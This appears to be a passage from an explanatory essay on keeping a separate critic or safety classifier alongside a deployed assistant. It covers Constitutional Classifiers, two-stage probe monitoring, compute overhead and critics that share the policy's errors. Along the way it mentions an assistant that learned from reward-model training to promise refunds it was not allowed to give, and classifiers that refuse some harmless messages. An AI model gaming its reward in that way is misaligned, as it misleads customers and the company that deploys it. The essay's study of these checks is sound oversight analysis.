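The developers also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue, and trained the model further on those. LaMDA therefore used the ratings both in training and at deployment. *LaMDA* reports large gains in safety and quality from the combination but doesn't separate the effects of the two uses.

A policy without a critic can learn to answer "I don't know", and models trained to verify their own work can also score it. But if the policy has only learned when to refuse, the provider can't make it more or less cautious by changing a single threshold.

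### The critics that products already run

Many deployed assistants still have a critic in the form of a safety classifier. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, list screening prompts and outputs among the usual jobs of the small models that surround a large one. They are selling a chip for such jobs and estimate that it would return a verdict within a millisecond, about 38 times faster than a current Nvidia B300. The chip doesn't exist yet, but their comparison implies that a B300 returns a verdict in less than 40 milliseconds.

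*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. One checks the user's message. Another checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. The team trained this second classifier on every prefix of each example, labelling each prefix by whether the full text was harmful.

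Labels of this kind had worked poorly for token-level guidance, as described earlier. They suit a safety classifier better because it only has to detect, before too much harmful text has appeared, that the reply is heading toward forbidden content, and doesn't have to choose the next token.

These classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A provider with a million messages a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

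The overhead has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the 2026 system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Most of the saving came from not running the expensive classifier on everything. A simple probe reads the internal activations that the assistant has already computed while writing its reply. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier for a proper judgement. If the probe adds a, the classifier adds b, and a fraction q of exchanges reaches the second stage, the average overhead is

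a + q b

The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with running a full classifier on every exchange. The remaining overhead is about 1%, so the full classifier would have added roughly 40%. If the probe used almost no compute, the system could send one exchange in 40 to the classifier and keep the overhead at about 1%. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal.

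These figures weaken the claim that any inference-time critic requires too much compute for a large product. But a safety classifier screens one reply and requires no extra drafts, so the figures don't apply to best-of-16, which adds about 1,660% to the compute for one reply with a scorer of the illustrative size.

Safety classifiers also judge only whether text breaks a rule, not whether it is a good answer, so they would let the unauthorised refund promise through. The provider could build a similar two-stage check for false promises, with a probe that takes little compute screening every reply and a verifier examining the suspicious ones. It is an open question whether a probe can detect a false promise as reliably as a dangerous request, because whether a promise is false depends on the company's refund rules.

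### Changing the standard after training

Suppose a regulator requires every reply about a disputed charge to mention the customer's right to an independent review. A provider whose standards are all in the policy's weights might have to collect new comparisons, retrain both the reward model and the policy, and test the result. With a separate critic, it could change what the critic rewards or blocks without retraining the policy.

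Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers for this kind of change. They start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model writes example requests and replies for each kind, and other programs translate and paraphrase them to add variety. They then train the classifiers on the results. To change the standard, they edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. They did this during the project when they wrote a new constitution about chemical weapons for an improved set of classifiers.

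This is still a training run, but the developers don't have to retrain or retest the assistant's general abilities. Moving a threshold is much quicker and requires no training.

The new rule could instead be added to the policy's prompt before each conversation. This would probably work for the regulator's rule, and it needs neither a critic nor extra drafts. Many changes that used to need training now take only a sentence in a prompt, so less is lost by having no critic than would have been with older models. But Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, point out that prompts may not capture complex preferences that are hard to put into words. A reward model can learn such a preference from examples of what people chose.

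A changed critic can also choose only from the drafts the policy writes. If one draft in 100 meets the new standard, a set of 16 will include a suitable one about 15% of the time. Otherwise, the critic can reject all 16 but can't write a better one.

Takakura and colleagues train one policy for several possible critics. In their simplest example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One critic gives it a reward of 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other gives 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. A policy trained on the average of the two always answers 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.75 from either critic. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they are all the same.

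If the developer knows that a critic will choose between two drafts, the best policy is to draw each answer uniformly at random from 0 to 1. Under either standard, the better of two such drafts has an average reward of 0.83. With more drafts, the best policy concentrates its answers near 0 and 1, and the critic picks from whichever end scores higher under its standard.

For the support desk, the two standards might be brief, formal replies for business customers and warmer ones for households. A policy trained on the average could have a tone that suits neither group. Takakura and colleagues report better compromises between conflicting rewards in experiments with real language models. But if the provider knows which kind of customer is writing, it can put that in the prompt and get the right tone in one draft.

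### Noticing an unfamiliar complaint

Suppose the provider introduces a new connection fee, and customers start asking about it in words the policy never saw during training. The policy might confuse it with an older fee and give a fluent but wrong explanation. A system without a critic would treat this reply the same as a correct one.

Scores could reveal the problem if the provider grouped them by topic, but the overall average would hide it. Suppose the provider receives 2,000 messages a day, 40 of them about the new fee, and the replies to those 40 score one standard deviation below normal on average. The overall average then falls by 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice because it ordinarily varies by about that much from day to day. The average for the 40 fee messages ordinarily varies by about 0.16, so the provider would see a fall six times that size on the first day.

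The provider can do this kind of monitoring without making the customer wait by storing its replies and scoring them overnight. This keeps streaming and requires only one scoring pass per reply. If a scoring pass takes a tenth of the compute of a draft, that adds 0.1g per message, or 0.005g if the provider scores a random twentieth of its replies. Overnight scoring is too late to stop a bad reply, but it can help the provider catch a mistake before it continues for weeks. So a provider that distils its reward model into the policy could still keep the reward model for monitoring, even if it has good reasons not to rerank.

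The signal may also be missing when the provider needs it most. Yu, Wu and Block found that a reward model can give its highest scores to wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. If the wrong explanation of the fee is polite and clear, the scores may not fall. A sudden rise in customers who write back about the same charge might be better evidence, and tracking it requires no model.

### When the critic has the same faults

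The case against keeping a critic is strongest when the critic learned from the same labels as the policy. If training against a reward model led the policy to promise refunds it shouldn't, running that reward model on every reply takes more compute and catches none of those promises. Doing so can also lead the company to trust replies that have had no independent check.

A critic can make a product worse if people rely on it too much. Suppose human reviewers read every reply about money and catch 90% of unauthorised refund promises before the company sends them. The provider then installs a critic and asks the reviewers to read only the replies it flags. If the critic flags 30% of the unauthorised promises and the reviewers catch 90% of those, they now catch only 27% of the total. The critic's overall accuracy might still be high, because most replies are good and it passes nearly all of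 them.

A critic can also accurately measure something other than truth. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and concluded that an answer with good supporting evidence may still be false. The system could select a misleading quotation even from an authoritative source. Its critic had learned to judge whether a quotation supported a claim, so it could give a high score to a false claim with a convincing quotation. A reader might trust that answer more than the same claim without a source.

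This argument doesn't apply to a critic whose mistakes differ from the policy's. In tests of the 2026 safety system, Anthropic found that the probe and the separate classifier each caught cases the other missed, even though the probe reads the assistant's own activations. So a critic can share a network with the policy without sharing all its errors, at least when the critic has learned from different labels.

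A critic may be most useful when it has access to information that the policy lacks. The policy and the reward model both judge the refund promise only from its wording. A verifier that looks up the customer's account can check whether the company charged her twice and whether the assistant is allowed to refund her, however politely the reply is written.
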